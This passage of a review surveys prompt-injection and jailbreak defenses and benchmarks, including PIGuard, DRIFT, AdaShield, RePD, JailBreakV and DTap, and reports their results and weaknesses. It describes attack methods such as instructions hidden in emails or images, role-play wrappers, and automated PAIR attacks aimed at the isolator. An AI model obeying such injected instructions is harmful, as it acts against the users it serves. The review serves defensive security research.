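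This raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3%, accuracy on other harmless text from 81.4% to 85.7%, and the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 77.4%. An existing method for correcting such biases improved the NotInject score almost as much but reduced the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

The NotInject result probably overstates the improvement because the same model, following the same instructions, wrote both the test sentences and the corrective training sentences. Part of the gain also reversed an earlier drop from 75.2% to 64.3%, which occurred when the researchers added injections in formats such as emails and spreadsheets. The smaller improvement on other harmless text is more convincing because that text came from separate collections.

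Even after retraining, the filter missed nearly a quarter of the attacks and flagged about one in seven harmless texts. At that rate, it would raise far too many false alarms for an assistant that reads hundreds of emails a day. The attacks also came from existing collections, whereas a real attacker could download the filter and reword an injection until it passed.

Hugging Face recorded 18,276 downloads of the official PIGuard model in one month, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard* lists PIGuard as the default version in its guardrail library. PIGuard was built to reduce over-defense, but on *PIGuard onnx*, the Hugging Face page for a converted copy of the model, an outside developer reports that the default setting still blocks too much harmless text. That setting flags a text when the model's estimated probability of an injection is above 50%, and the developer recommends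 90%.

### DRIFT

InjecGuard can stop an attack only if it recognises it. DRIFT also limits what an agent may do, so an injection can fail even if the agent would have followed it. Liu is the second of DRIFT's six authors.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read Anna's email about a team lunch and put the lunch in the calendar. The email contains the lunch details and an unrelated instruction for the assistant to send everyone in the office a photo of a cat.

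Before the assistant opens the email, a language model called the Secure Planner uses only the user's request to plan two steps: reading the email and creating a calendar entry. It also writes a checklist for each step, which might require the entry's date to come from Anna's email. The checklists are needed because an injection could make the assistant misuse a tool that the plan allows. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a flight from Paris to London and an injected instruction to book one from London to New York.

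When the assistant opens the email, a second component, the Injection Isolator, checks the text for instructions that conflict with the user's request. It should remove the line about the cat before the text enters the assistant's memory. This step can also stop injections that don't involve a tool, such as an instruction to recommend a certain hotel in the final answer.

If the isolator misses the line and the assistant tries to send the photo, the Dynamic Validator compares that action with the plan. It allows unplanned actions that only read information, so the assistant could check the calendar for a clash. For actions that change data or affect other people, a language model judges whether they fit the user's request. Sending the photo doesn't fit, so the assistant would have to ask the user for permission. In their tests, the researchers counted every request for permission as a refusal.

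DRIFT probably wouldn't notice if the email gave the wrong date for the lunch, because a false date is not an instruction.

Li and colleagues tested DRIFT on AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, travel, messaging and office work, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They also tested its parts separately:

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
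| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner only | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three parts | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

The full system stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about six fewer tasks per hundred when not under attack. It also used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A fixed plan provided most of the security but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by about a third, and the validator recovered most of that loss. For an agent that can do little damage, the isolator alone may be the better choice.

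The researchers also tried to defeat DRIFT. They wrote injections telling the isolator that the text contained no conflicting instructions, and used PAIR, an automated method that revises an attack after it fails. The attack success rate rose only to about 2% in each test. These results are encouraging, but they optimized the PAIR attacks on only a few cases. They also assumed that attackers could target only the isolator. An outside team might not assume this, because the researchers say elsewhere that updates to the plan draw on information from recent interactions.

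DRIFT did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that Hao Li, Ning Zhang, Xiao and others built without Liu. All the defenses performed poorly. Simple methods, such as repeating the user's request, left attack success rates above 35%. CaMeL, which fixes its rules in advance and had stopped every attack on AgentDojo, completed no tasks. DRIFT had the best balance of security and usefulness, but Li and colleagues conclude that current defenses are far from ready for practical use. AgentDyn is probably the better guide to everyday use, since people often give agents tasks that can't be fully planned in advance.

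### AGrail, AdaShield and RePD

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Liu is the third of seven authors. The guardrail is meant to prevent attacks and also accidents, such as an agent moving a file and overwriting another with the same name. One language model proposes safety checks, and a second carries them out or discards them. The system stores the useful checks to reuse on similar actions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet running the guardrail, no prompt injection succeeded in the team's operating-system tests, and about 96% of harmless actions went through. The guardrail was weaker against an attack hidden in web pages, which succeeded 17% of the time on average.

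*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) protects models that read images. An attacker can put a harmful request inside a picture and add an innocent-looking question, which may get past safety training that dealt mainly with text. AdaShield counters this by adding a safety instruction to the user's input. During training, a second language model rewrites the instruction when it fails, which produces a collection of instructions for different situations. AdaShield then adds the best match for each new input, or nothing if no match is close enough. Yu Wang and Liu contributed equally, and Muhao Chen is also an author.

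On LLaVA 1.5, AdaShield reduced the success rate of one such attack, FigStep, from 70.5% to 10.5%. The model's score on a test of general ability barely changed, from 36.8 to 36.3. However, the attack's success rate was measured by checking answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", which the safety instructions often tell the model to use. When GPT judged the answers instead, the rate still fell from 87.2% to 22.3%.

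A simpler version with one fixed instruction stopped every attack on another model, MiniGPT-v2, but cut that model's general-ability score from 14.8 to 1.4. The adaptive version also stopped every attack, and the score fell only to 13.9.

Other researchers have confirmed part of this result. In *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defenses, the adaptive version reduced the average success rate of another image attack from about 22% to 2% across six models. This is good evidence that AdaShield works on more models than its designers tried. But the comparison used prepared attacks of a kind the designers had already tested, so it is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. AdaShield was still a standard comparison in January 2026, when *MTMCS-Bench*, a study of safety in longer conversations, included it.

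*RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) defends against text jailbreaks that wrap a harmful question in a role-play story or a code. It keeps a library of known wrappers and finds the one closest to each incoming prompt. It then shows the model a worked example of separating such a wrapper from the question inside it. The model has to state the real question before it answers, which makes a harmful one easier to refuse. Liu is the second of the three authors, and the attacks used for testing included his own AutoDAN.

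Wang and colleagues report that RePD reduced attack success by 87.2%. Their introduction gives its average error rate on harmless prompts as 8.2%, which is inconsistent with the rates of 1% to 6% they give for the individual models. RePD varies the wording of its instructions at random to make them harder for an attacker to work around. Its reliance on a library is still a weakness, since a new kind of wrapper may not resemble anything in the library.

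Liu also worked on ROM (2026), which aims to stop the kind of needless reasoning that *ReasoningBomb* was meant to cause. This could save providers money even when nobody is attacking, as long as it doesn't cut short the reasoning that hard questions need.

### Safety tests

AdaShield deals with harmful content in pictures, but ordinary text jailbreaks may be a bigger problem for models that read images. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *JailBreakV* with JailBreakV-28K, a set of 20,000 text jailbreaks, each paired with a picture, and 8,000 attacks that rely on the picture itself. Weidi Luo, Siyuan Ma and Liu contributed equally to the paper.

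The text jailbreaks succeeded 50.5% of the time on average across ten open models. The accompanying picture made little difference, even when it was blank or random noise. The image attacks succeeded at most 30% of the time on any model. Luo and colleagues conclude that these models inherit weaknesses from the language models inside them, so developers have to secure both text and image inputs.

That conclusion is convincing, but the comparison between text and image attacks isn't quite fair. The team generated almost 90,000 text jailbreaks, kept the 5,000 that worked on the most language models, and paired each with four types of picture. They don't describe a similar selection for the image attacks. Text jailbreaks chosen at random would probably have done worse.

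Luo and colleagues say that researchers need permission to access the test set. This is more cautious than the open release of AutoDAN-Turbo's library.

*MuirBench* measures reliability more than security. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) wrote or collected its 2,600 multiple-choice questions, which require a model to compare or combine several images, for example by putting pictures in order or finding differences between them. Each answerable question has a nearly identical partner with no correct answer, to test whether a model can identify questions it can't answer. Liu is one of seven equal contributors listed after the two lead authors.

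The best model, GPT-4o, got 68.0% right, compared with 93.2% for people. It scored 26.8 percentage points lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The paired questions are still useful, because a model that guesses confidently can look better on an ordinary test than it is.

The newest and largest of these projects, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Xun Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests agents in simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 areas of work. Xiaogeng Liu is one of its eleven core contributors. Of the platform's 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks and the rest are ordinary work for measuring usefulness. An automated attacker tries different approaches and revises them when they fail, and people then review the results.

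To decide whether an attack worked, the platform checks what happened in the simulated service, for example whether a payment went through. This is more reliable than reading the agent's answer. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and only then refused, so checking only for a refusal would have counted those attacks as failures.

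All the agents were vulnerable. Attacks by a third party succeeded 55.7% of the time on agents built with Google's kit. When the user was the attacker, the highest success rate was 59.6%, against the open-source agent OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even against the most robust agent, Claude Code, attacks succeeded more than 25% of the time.

These rates don't measure how often attacks will succeed against ordinary users, because the team chose attacks that had already worked on a stand-in agent. They may also understate the danger from someone who adapts an attack to one agent. Safety instructions in the agents' prompts helped, but sophisticated attacks could still get past them, so Chen and colleagues recommend external guardrails or built-in limits on what an agent can do. For agents that can send messages or spend money, that favours a design like DRIFT's over added instructions alone.
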